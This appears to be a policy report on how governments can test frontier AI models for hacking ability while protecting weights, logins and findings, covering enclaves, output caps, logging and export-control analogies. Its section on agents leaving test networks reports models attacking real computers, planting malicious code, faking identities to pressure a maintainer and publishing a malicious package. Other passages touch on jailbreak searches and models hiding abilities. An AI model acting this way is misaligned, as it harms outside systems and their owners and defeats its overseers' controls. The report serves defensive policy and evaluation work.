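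Most questions about dangerous abilities concern what a model can do, which testers can see in its outputs once its refusals are removed. This is the best argument against demands for weights. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase is good for the public, but testers can learn less and less about the underlying ability from the ordinary product. An agency worried about hacking therefore has a strong claim to a version without safeguards and a much weaker claim to the weights.

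| Question | Least access likely to answer it | What could justify more |
|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguards stop people who try to get round them? | The public version through an API, with details of the filters | Testers can't tell which safeguard is blocking them |
| Can the model break into a well-defended network? | A safeguards-off version through an API | Its recorded reasoning suggests that it is failing on purpose |
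| Could customers train dangerous behaviour back in? | Fine-tuning through an API | Attackers could use a training method that the API doesn't offer |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Recorded reasoning and fine-tuning | The results conflict, and internal states might explain why |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | A view of internal states | The search needs tools that run only on the weights themselves |

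Even in the last row, the agency uses the model on site rather than receiving a copy. It would have a serious case for a copy if it had evidence that the developer was tampering with tests, or if the test material was too secret to take to the company and no technical arrangement could protect it. Both situations are possible but unusual.

### What British testers learned about GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test ran on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack by itself. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute was testing whether a model could find and exploit a way into a network whose designers had planned for attacks and left no deliberate route in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2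 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The testers saw both Astra models form and test hypotheses about the network and build their own tools, which no model had done before on the institute's ranges.

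The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had versions of the models with the safeguards against hacking disabled. This was the access that mattered, because everything they reported concerns what the models did to a network, which testers can observe without seeing the weights. The findings were still serious enough for the institute to say they support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating, the highest in the company's framework for hacking risk.

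The test left several things open:

- No security team was watching the network, so nobody knows whether the models could have avoided detection.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, roughly as if an attacker had already got a foothold.
- The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- The results don't show what the public version would do, and OpenAI says it launched that version with tighter safeguards.

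A copy of the weights would have fixed none of these. Fixing the first three requires a better range, and the institute already plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold. Fixing the fourth requires the public version. When a test leaves officials uncertain, they should check whether the uncertainty comes from the model or from the test.

The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because other methods might draw more out of the models. That is a poor reason to demand more access if the purpose was to find out whether the models could break in, since a success at a low level of access already answers that question. Arguments for more access should start from a model's failure, and even then it may be enough to change the test and keep the same access. The institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time,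 more computing or different prompts.

### What 300 failures can prove

Twelve successes in 12 runs are enough to show that a model can do something, but 12 failures are weak evidence that it can't, because they are consistent with a success rate as high as 22%. Testers need many more failures to draw useful conclusions about safety.

Suppose testers set a safeguards-off model to break into a simulated power-station network 300 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, each run would have a 99% chance of failing, and the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A model with a success rate of 1% or more would therefore produce this result less than one time in twenty. The usual way to put this is that the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. The exact bound, p, comes from solving

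(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.0099. A good shortcut when there are no successes is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

The test shows that the model doesn't routinely break into such networks for anyone who asks, so an official who feared that it did can stop worrying about attempts like those tested. It doesn't show that the model can't break in. If criminals made 10,000 similar attempts at a success rate of 1%, they would succeed about 100 times. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures. If each run cost $168, the 300 trials would cost about $50,000 and the 30,000 about $5 million.

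The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Testers might reach 300 by running 30 different tasks ten times each. If the model fails a task for the same reason every time, they have closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. If the model recognises the test and holds back, the trials don't represent its real behaviour, and running more of them won't help.

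An adversary who adapts causes a deeper problem. He can simply keep trying, and a 1% chance on each independent attempt gives him a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A cleverer attacker searches for a phrasing that works. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 reliably gets the model to do the job and the rest never work. Testers who try 300 phrasings at random have a 97% chance of missing it. Their 1% upper bound on the average success rate is still correct, because the true average is 0.01%. But the attacker learns from each failure instead of choosing at random, and once he finds the right phrasing, he can succeed almost every time and post it online for everybody else.

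Something like this happened in June, when the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards after government testers had examined them. Testers should therefore spend part of their time behaving like attackers, changing tactics after each failure instead of repeating a fixed set of tasks. Fine-tuning and access to internal states can make the search for a way past safeguards much faster, which is one of the better reasons to move to a higher level of access.

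Testers can never rule out a better attack, even if they hold the weights, because no number of failed attacks proves that one doesn't exist. If that uncertainty were enough to justify deeper access, every test would justify a demand for a copy of the model. A law should instead require officials to name the method they want to try next, say why their current access doesn't allow it, and explain what decision the result could change.

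### Testing without handing over the model

Sometimes testers have good reason to hide their questions from the developer. The questions may be classified, or the developer might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and so make later scores meaningless. API access doesn't solve this, which gives agencies a respectable argument for taking a copy of the weights. A secure enclave offers another way. It is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a test in one works:

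1. One side rents a cloud computer with special chips and starts the enclave. The chips encrypt everything in memory with a temporary key that the cloud company can't read.
2. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running, and each side checks that this is the software it agreed to.
3. The developer uploads the model and the testers upload their questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, as long as those parts can use only a list of approved functions that send nothing out.
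5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried a small version in 2024 with the British institute and Anthropic. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the partners used GPT-2, a five-year-old open model, in place of Anthropic's own and tested it on five rows of a biology dataset. Because the pilot involved no secrets, it showed only that the parts could work together.

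The next attempt used information that was actually secret. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside organisations had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. The nonprofit AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither organisation could see the weights and that Google could not see the questions or the answers.

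The protection adds little computing. Trask and colleagues put the increase at under 5%, a figure they take from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than from the pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that on newer chips, with the right settings, protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones. The main burden is staff time, because both sides need lawyers to agree terms and engineers to review code. An agency that wants results before a launch would have to do much of this work in advance.

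In the pilot, the testers also had to take more on trust than the design is meant to require. Google couldn't rebuild the model's software entirely from open parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The protection also depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together against a user. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the enclave, so a tester who distrusted Google would have had limited reassurance. A government could insist on another company's cloud, but then the developer would have to trust that company with its weights.

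Model size is another limit, because the pilot ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold it. Trask and colleagues say the largest models will require clusters of protected machines.

For purpose limits, the approval step is the most attractive part of the design. Officials can't quietly use the model for a new purpose, because new software would need the developer's consent and would change the signed hash. But the secrecy that protects the testers' questions also leaves the developer without a record of them. An agency could slip requests for working attack code in among its test questions and keep the answers. A testing order could reduce that risk by letting only scores leave the enclave, or by storing an encrypted log that a judge can open.

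An enclave suits a fixed list of secret questions better than a test like Zero Energy, in which a model works for hours against a network of machines. Trask and colleagues only speculate about using enclaves for hacking tests. For now, an agency running such a test would do better with API access to a version of the model without safeguards, and a binding promise from the developer not to train on what the testers send.

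## Keeping models and findings safe in testers' hands

Even testers who never receive the weights hold things worth stealing, including logins to a version of the model without safeguards and reports on how they got it to do dangerous things. Some testers will later work for somebody else. In hacking tests, the model can also do damage by itself if it escapes the simulated network. A safeguard against one of these problems often does nothing about the others. For example, a limit on outgoing data makes it hard to copy weights but won't stop a contractor from sharing a password.

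### Copied weights

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the file is so big. A model with one trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte if each weight needs a single byte. A thief could copy that file in about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, but it would take 100 days if the hardware let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the building.

Such a cap works however the thief got in. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than that, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. The 100 days is an upper limit, though, because thieves can compress weights before sending them, a risk that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines.

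The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in time. The sign to look for is outgoing traffic that stays close to the cap day after day when the planned tests need much less. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends requiring every message that leaves the model's server to match an incoming request, which would make unexplained traffic stand out.

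Experts disagree about whether limits on output are practical. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*. Some thought these limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

Whether a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would hinder testers probably depends on their level of access. Ten gigabytes holds more than a billion words of plain text, far more than most evaluations produce in a day. Internal states take up much more space. A model with 100 layers of 10,000 numbers each, at two bytes a number, would produce 2 megabytes of internal states for every token (a word or part of a word), so 10 gigabytes would cover only 5,000 tokens, or about eight pages of text. Testers who need internal states would have to analyse them on the developer's side and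 take away only the results. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach for developers' own staff.

A developer's cap doesn't protect a copy that the developer has already handed over, so every laboratory with a copy, including the government's, needs its own cap. Ten countries besides Britain have set up testing bodies. Suppose that ten bodies each hold a copy of the same model, and that each has an independent 1% chance of a breach in any year. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, and over five years it rises to nearly 40%.

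The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. One careless holder can also add more risk than all the others combined. If nine bodies each have a 1% risk and the tenth has a 10% risk, the overall yearly risk is almost 18%. The holders' risks aren't independent, because they may all use the same flawed software. This makes a year with at least one breach somewhat less likely than the calculation implies, but any breach may hit several holders at once. For model weights, the number of holders breached hardly matters, because a thief needs only one copy.

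### Stolen logins

In April 2026 outsiders reportedly used a tester's login to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A small group in a private online forum got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, to work out where the model was.

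Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and said it had no sign of the activity spreading further. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the group probably did have access. The group was still using the model when the story came out, which suggests that a journalist learned of the breach before the company's monitoring caught it. The group had reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice.

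*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a security executive who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. The risk of losing a login therefore depends more on the number of people with access than on the number of organisations. If 1,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a login in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 63%.

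A testing body can reduce this risk by giving each tester a personal login that works only with a physical security key, only from approved computers, and only until the test ends. It should also keep the list of testers short. If a login is stolen anyway, the developer may notice it being used from an unfamiliar place or for work unrelated to the test. In the Mythos case, anyone who had compared the group's harmless requests with the contractor's job of evaluating the model would have found them odd.

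### Reports on how to get dangerous results

A good test report explains its methods so that others can check them. For a test of dangerous abilities, this means writing instructions for getting past a model's refusals or making it better at hacking. Such a report might take up only 2 megabytes, so 5,000 copies could be sent out in a day without exceeding the 10-gigabyte cap. Better monitoring of the model's output doesn't solve this problem either. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a way to detect data hidden in a model's replies and concluded that the method could slow the bulk theft of weights but not prevent the theft of small secrets.

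Governments have required companies to document their security weaknesses before. From 2007 to 2023, US rules required facilities with dangerous chemicals to report what they held, how an attacker might get at it, and how they protected it. The facilities submitted these reports through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. On 23 January 2024, a hacker broke into the system through a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access device and installed a program for running commands on that device.

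The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the tool, is the US government's main adviser on defending civilian networks. It spotted the intruder after three days and took the system offline. CISA (2024) found no evidence that the hacker had taken data or moved beyond the Ivanti device, and said it had encrypted the submissions and kept the keys out of the hacker's reach. It still warned companies that the hacker might have seen their vulnerability assessments and security plans.

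The programme had expired the previous July, as CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft* notes, so the government was still storing the submissions six months after it lost the power to demand them. CISA's letter to the companies is dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion, although The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* says the outlet first reported the attack in March. If a test report on an AI model leaked, the developer would need to know within hours so that it could change its filters before criminals tried the method in the report.

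The loss of the NSA's hacking tools had far worse consequences. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them online. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries, by RAND's count. In June NotPetya also used it and caused an estimated $10 billion or more in damage. The public still doesn't know how the group got the tools.

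The NSA had built those tools for spying, so the case is weak evidence of how often testing bodies lose sensitive material. But a hacking evaluation can produce very similar material, such as working attacks on widely used software. The NSA also lost control of its tools despite presumably having better security than any civilian testing body.

The simplest precaution is to write two reports. One gives the finding, for example that the model broke into a defended network in 12 of 12 runs, and can go to everyone who has to act on it. The other contains the prompts, the training examples and any working attacks, and should go only to the developer and the few officials who need to repeat the test. Slightly different wording in each copy would help investigators trace a leak. The developer would probably be the first to notice a leak, when strangers start sending the testers' prompts to its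 public model.

### Testers who change jobs

A tester who resigns and returns her laptop still remembers what she learned. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that people can pass on some technical know-how in a short conversation, or pick it up from a glance at a screen. The RAND report is about methods for building better AI systems, but the same is surely true of a trick for getting past a model's refusals.

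Testing bodies can at least close an employee's accounts on the day she resigns, check that she has no notes at home, and make her duty of secrecy outlast the job. They can also ask her to report where she goes next. EU rules apply such safeguards unevenly. The European Commission's outside experts must maintain security measures only during their appointment, although their duty of secrecy continues afterwards. A developer's outside advisers who see the Commission's full file must, for three years after the investigation, report if they join the developer or a competitor.

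Banning testers from joining a developer would be stricter, but it would also make it harder to hire good people. It seems reasonable to bar a tester who has just examined a company's unreleased model from working for a direct competitor for a few months. Barring her from working for any AI company for several years probably isn't reasonable, since few specialists would accept the job.

Officials are least likely to detect this kind of leak. A competitor's next model might suddenly do well on a secret test, or use an unusual technique that testers saw elsewhere, but the competitor could have achieved either without leaked information. A testing body should therefore limit what each person learns. For example, someone who builds the simulated network doesn't need to know how a colleague got round the model's refusals.

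### Agents that leave the test network

In summer 2026 several models attacked real computers during hacking tests. The 19 unsanctioned actions at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came from a single evaluation of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused.

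The testers had given the agents internet access to measure what a real attacker could do. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The team detected it through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a monitor for the evaluation itself.

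According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in some cases months earlier. The models were working in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, where a misunderstanding had left the internet connection open. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Neither Irregular nor the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

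Even that search missed an incident from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found the incident in August while collecting records for an outside review. It then scanned about 481 million records from a broader set and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work earlier in the year, but admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, above all those run by outside companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

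- Run the agent in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and keep the access keys outside it.
- Check the seal before every evaluation, partly by having the model try to escape under close supervision.
- Make sure that the task is solvable, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for a way round it.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
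- Use a live monitor that alerts a human and ends the run if the model goes beyond its limits.

The AISI incident supports the advice about solvable tasks, because errors in some prompts had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The institute is also adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

These rules are harder to enforce when testing is compulsory. Anthropic could pause outside hacking tests after the incidents and resume them once testers had accepted its conditions. Under a testing order, a developer that cut off the government's access for the same reason would risk a fine. A law should therefore require official testers to follow rules like these. It should also let a developer suspend access for a day or two without penalty if the agent has reached real computers, as long as the developer tells a judge or another independent reviewer why.

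### RAND's security levels, and who meets them

A developer that has to hand over weights will want to know whether the government can protect them. The usual standard is RAND's set of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop. Each level includes the safeguards of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of safeguards it adds |
|---|---|---|
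| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers who attack opportunistically | Records of every sensitive use of the weights, limits on copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Weights reachable only through restricted software, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Output caps built into hardware, tamper-resistant logs |
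| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading developers near the middle of the scale, at roughly SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for instance, limits outgoing data through its network settings, whereas SL4 requires hardware limits. The rating is an informed estimate, not an audit, and Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' security claims are accurate.

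SL5 is further off. In 2024, RAND thought it impossible, at least without help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Under their draft, developers would keep weights on a network with no outside connection, use hardware to cap outgoing data, and allow nobody to enter the most sensitive areas alone.

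CAISI, the AI Security Institute and the AI Office do not appear to have published a security level for themselves. But governments can use secure buildings, background checks and encryption devices that private companies often can't get, so a defence laboratory might be safer than the developer's own data centre. CAISI would struggle to build such a place by itself on $10 million a year. The loss of the NSA tools is a reason not to accept an agency's reputation as proof that it is secure.

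The security a testing body needs depends on what it holds. A body that only has logins and test reports doesn't need a hardware cap on outgoing weights, but one that demands a copy of the weights should first show an independent assessor that its security is at least as strong as the developer's. Otherwise thieves will target the government's copy instead. RAND makes the same point about companies, where strong security around one copy is no use if another copy is less secure.

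### Should developers log official tests?

Under the EU's implementing regulation, the Commission can have a developer stop logging the Commission's access as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. According to Digital Watch, the draft would have gone further by letting officials have logging measures disabled and removed.

Officials have good reasons to keep test questions from developers. A developer could train its next model on the questions, which might also reveal what the Commission suspects, or that an employee has been talking to it.

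But disabling the logs protects the Commission less than it first appears. The developer's computers still have to process every question, so a dishonest company could record them secretly. An honest company would obey, and would lose one of its main ways of noticing a theft. (A secure enclave would hide the questions from both, where one is practical.)

Not recording what official testers do has serious drawbacks. RAND's framework requires records of all sensitive interactions with the weights from SL2 upwards, so a developer that stopped recording official testers with access to the weights would fall below the standard for stopping ordinary professional hackers. If someone stole a Commission tester's login, as the forum group reportedly used a contractor's, the developer couldn't see what the thief did. Anthropic would never have found its four incidents without stored records. The Commission's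 own testers could keep the records instead, but then the officials whose conduct might be in question would hold the only evidence of it.

The word "necessary" in the regulation suggests a compromise, in which the Commission could ask the developer to stop logging content but keep recording traffic. The Commission mostly needs to hide the content of its tests. To notice a theft, a developer mostly needs to know which account connected, when, from which computer, and how much data left. The data's destination set off the AI Security Institute's alarm before anyone had read what the agent was doing. The developer would learn roughly how large the test was, but that seems a minor disclosure. An output cap would also still work, because it limits traffic without recording any questions.

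Traffic records have one large gap. They can't show whether an official has asked the model for something outside the stated purpose. To cover that, a third party could hold a full record that neither side can read alone. It might work like this:

1. A program that both sides have inspected encrypts every question and answer and sends them to a custodian, such as a court or an independent auditor.
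2. The program gives the developer and the Commission a hash of each entry, so that nobody can change or delete one later without the other side noticing.
3. If either side has evidence of theft or misuse, it asks a judge to open the relevant part of the record.
4. The custodian deletes the record after a fixed period, unless a dispute is still running.

The custodian would become another target for thieves, and a tempting one, because the record would contain every method that worked. The custodian should therefore hold only the encrypted record, and somebody else should hold the key. The developer's computers would still handle the questions before the program encrypts them, so the Commission would have to trust the developer not to look at them, as it does when the logs are off.

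A sealed record can't alert the developer to a theft in progress, so the developer would still need live monitoring. Some companies already combine automated misuse checks with a promise to retain no customer data, as in the system Kovacs (2026) describes in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. An ordinary misuse check would go off constantly during a hacking test, so a version for official testers should instead flag departures from the testing order, such as an unknown computer or activity after the end date.

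No regulator seems to have tried such an arrangement for AI models, and it would be excessive for a short test of the public version. For a month with a safeguards-off model, the Commission could put something like this in its access decision:

> The provider shall not keep the content of the Commission's requests or the model's answers. It shall continue to record which account connects, when, from which computer, and how much data leaves the system. If this activity departs from the terms of this decision, the provider shall tell the Commission and the custodian within one hour and may suspend the account. The custodian shall hold an encrypted record of all requests and answers and release any part of it only by court order.

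## What export-control audits and weapons inspections teach

Governments examined other people's secrets for narrow purposes long before they tested AI models. US export officials trace where sensitive goods and know-how have gone, and international inspectors look for weapon ingredients in commercial chemical plants that have valuable trade secrets. Both groups work under rules meant to let them answer one question while keeping everything else private. United Nations inspectors in Iraq also had a narrow purpose, and their experience shows what can happen when intelligence agencies get involved.

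### Auditing exports from records

An export auditor checks whether an item went to a buyer, place and use that the rules allowed. The auditor can usually tell from the company's paperwork, and so seldom needs the item itself. BIS's *Part 762*, the record-keeping chapter of the US export regulations, requires companies to keep contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records for five years after an export or any later transfer they know about. Once an agency has asked for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without written permission, however old it is.

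Officials may inspect and copy these records for free. If a company keeps them electronically, it must provide the equipment and, where necessary, staff to find them. Officials first ask for voluntary cooperation. If that fails, they can issue a subpoena, and if the company ignores the subpoena, the Commerce Department can ask a district court to enforce it.

Some of these rules would be useful in a testing law. The export-control regulations require an electronic archive to preserve the first version of each record and to log every later change and who made it. A legislature could require the same of a developer's evaluation records and the testers' own logs. The regulations also list 36 types of document that companies needn't keep, from vessel logs to sales summaries, which prevents many disputes about what is covered.

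The rules are much weaker on who may inspect the records and why. BIS may designate any other US official to inspect them, and the inspection clause doesn't require officials to state a purpose. In practice, inspections are limited because most other departments have little use for shipping contracts. Nearly all of them could use a model, so a testing law that copied this clause would lack that practical limit and let an agency appoint almost any official as a tester.

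Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), the Commerce Department must withhold from the public any information it obtains through licence applications, record-keeping duties or investigations, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Congress can still see it. The same subsection requires agencies with enforcement duties to share relevant information with each other. It therefore protects a company's information well from journalists and competitors, but does not restrict what the government uses it for.

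### Checks abroad depend on the host

Because paperwork can be false, BIS also sends officials to look at buyers and goods abroad. Before BIS grants a licence, they may check that the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the item. After shipment, they may check that the item is where the buyer promised to put it. Officials can often settle these narrow questions in a visit of a few hours.

American officials have no authority to enter a factory in another country without the host government's permission. In China, for example, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding. When a host government stalls, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can penalize the company. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts what Americans can ship to it. After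 another 60 days, BIS moves to put it on the much harsher Entity List. That December, BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after successful checks and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

The policy seems to have worked on China and failed on Russia, which had less trade left to lose. It also punished companies for their governments' decisions. A European regulator that wants to test an American model could face the same choice. If Washington forbids the developer to give access, a fine under the AI Act would pressure Washington only through a company that may have been willing to cooperate.

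### Which government tests first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did, apparently as a general rule. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior administration official defended the request to Politico by pointing out that these are American companies, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

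Anthropic had apparently already complied. Stan reports that the company did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's announcement said was available only to a set of US organisations. The company said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

The Straits Times reported that the administration reversed itself within three weeks, so it's hard to know how settled the policy ever was. Both governments also helped Anthropic test Fable 5 before its June launch. That fits the official's account if the Americans went first, but it doesn't suggest a firm rule that Britain had to wait for them to finish.

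The stated aim of securing US systems before partners saw the models is sensible. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software gives its first users a head start in fixing or exploiting them. But using a model to fix American networks is different from testing its hacking ability. Britain runs much of the same software, so its defenders fell a week behind for every week they waited. If a government wants early access for defence as well as testing, the law should name both aims so that allies and developers know what they are waiting for.

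Taking turns would also be slow if other countries insisted on it. Britain and ten other countries have testing bodies. If each took 30 days and waited for the one before, the last would finish after 330 days, when the developer would probably have replaced the model. Joint tests would avoid the queue, but they would put foreigners in the same room as controlled technology, and American law may treat that as an export.

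### Foreign nationals on a test team

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The regulation treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an old guide that the agency still publishes, justify the deemed export rule on the grounds that nothing passes on design know-how better than working side by side in a laboratory. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. Sharing technology with anyone else requires a licence only if the technology is controlled and sending it to their country would require one.

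Suppose Commerce required a licence to send a model's weights to India or China but not to Britain, and a US testing body gave its team access to the weights. The table compares this rule with a letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026, which covered all foreign nationals.

| Tester | Licence needed under a rule for India and China? | Licence needed under a letter covering all foreign nationals? |
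|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | No | No |
| Indian citizen with a US green card | No | No |
| Indian citizen who later became British and keeps both passports | No, she counts as British | Yes |
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | Yes | Yes |

A team leader who doesn't know this could break the law by opening a file in front of the wrong colleague. The regulations have an exception for some exports made on behalf of US agencies, but Commerce can withhold exceptions, so a testing body shouldn't assume this one applies.

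What a team member can see matters as much as their nationality. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June directive, giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology, but letting them prompt the model probably isn't. On that reading, a team of mixed nationalities could test a model with its safeguards off through an API without a licence, but would need one to examine the weights on site. Access to internal states falls between the two, and nobody has decided whether it counts as a release. A testing body that settles for API access can therefore recruit from many more countries, and it has less to guard.

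The essay discusses Rozenshtein's theory that a single answer from a model could count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. Most customers will never receive such an answer, but testers examining a model for weapons knowledge deliberately try to get one. If the theory is right, a foreign tester who reads such an answer might receive a deemed export.

No general export rule currently singles out model weights. In January 2025 BIS created a control category for the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to the National Law Review, exporting them anywhere would have required a licence, with an exception for releases to some companies' permanent regular employees. An academic joining a test for a month would probably not have qualified for that exception. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*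 reports that the agency told its officials not to enforce the rule, which companies would have had to follow from May 2025. The remaining risk comes from letters about particular models, like the June directive. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce's withdrawal of that directive expressly covered deemed exports.

Commerce has already written the kind of clause a joint test would need. When it partly eased the directive, it expressly covered the listed partners' foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* notes. A licence for a joint test could likewise name the testing bodies, cover every approved team member and expire with the test. When applicants need a plan for protecting technology from unauthorised staff, BIS looks for physical and information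 security, screening, training, self-evaluation and management commitment. Those measures would protect a model better than restricting access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will be careless.

### Covering the secrets in a chemical plant

Export auditors mostly read files, but inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague also have to walk through working factories, because many weapon ingredients have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a solvent for inks but can also be used to make mustard gas. The inspectors work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997.

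In a routine inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors check a plant's declaration about the listed chemicals it makes or uses. At a plant handling chemicals in the treaty's second-highest risk group, they normally give at least 48 hours' notice and stay no more than 96 hours. The treaty also lets a country that suspects a violation demand a challenge inspection of any site in another country. The sole purpose of a challenge inspection must be to resolve that suspicion.

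Challenge inspections worried military bases and companies with valuable secrets, so the treaty's negotiators agreed on managed access. The inspected country may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to checking for listed chemicals and what they break down into
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
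- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas

These rights come with a duty. A country that keeps something covered must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object has nothing to do with the suspicion. It might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

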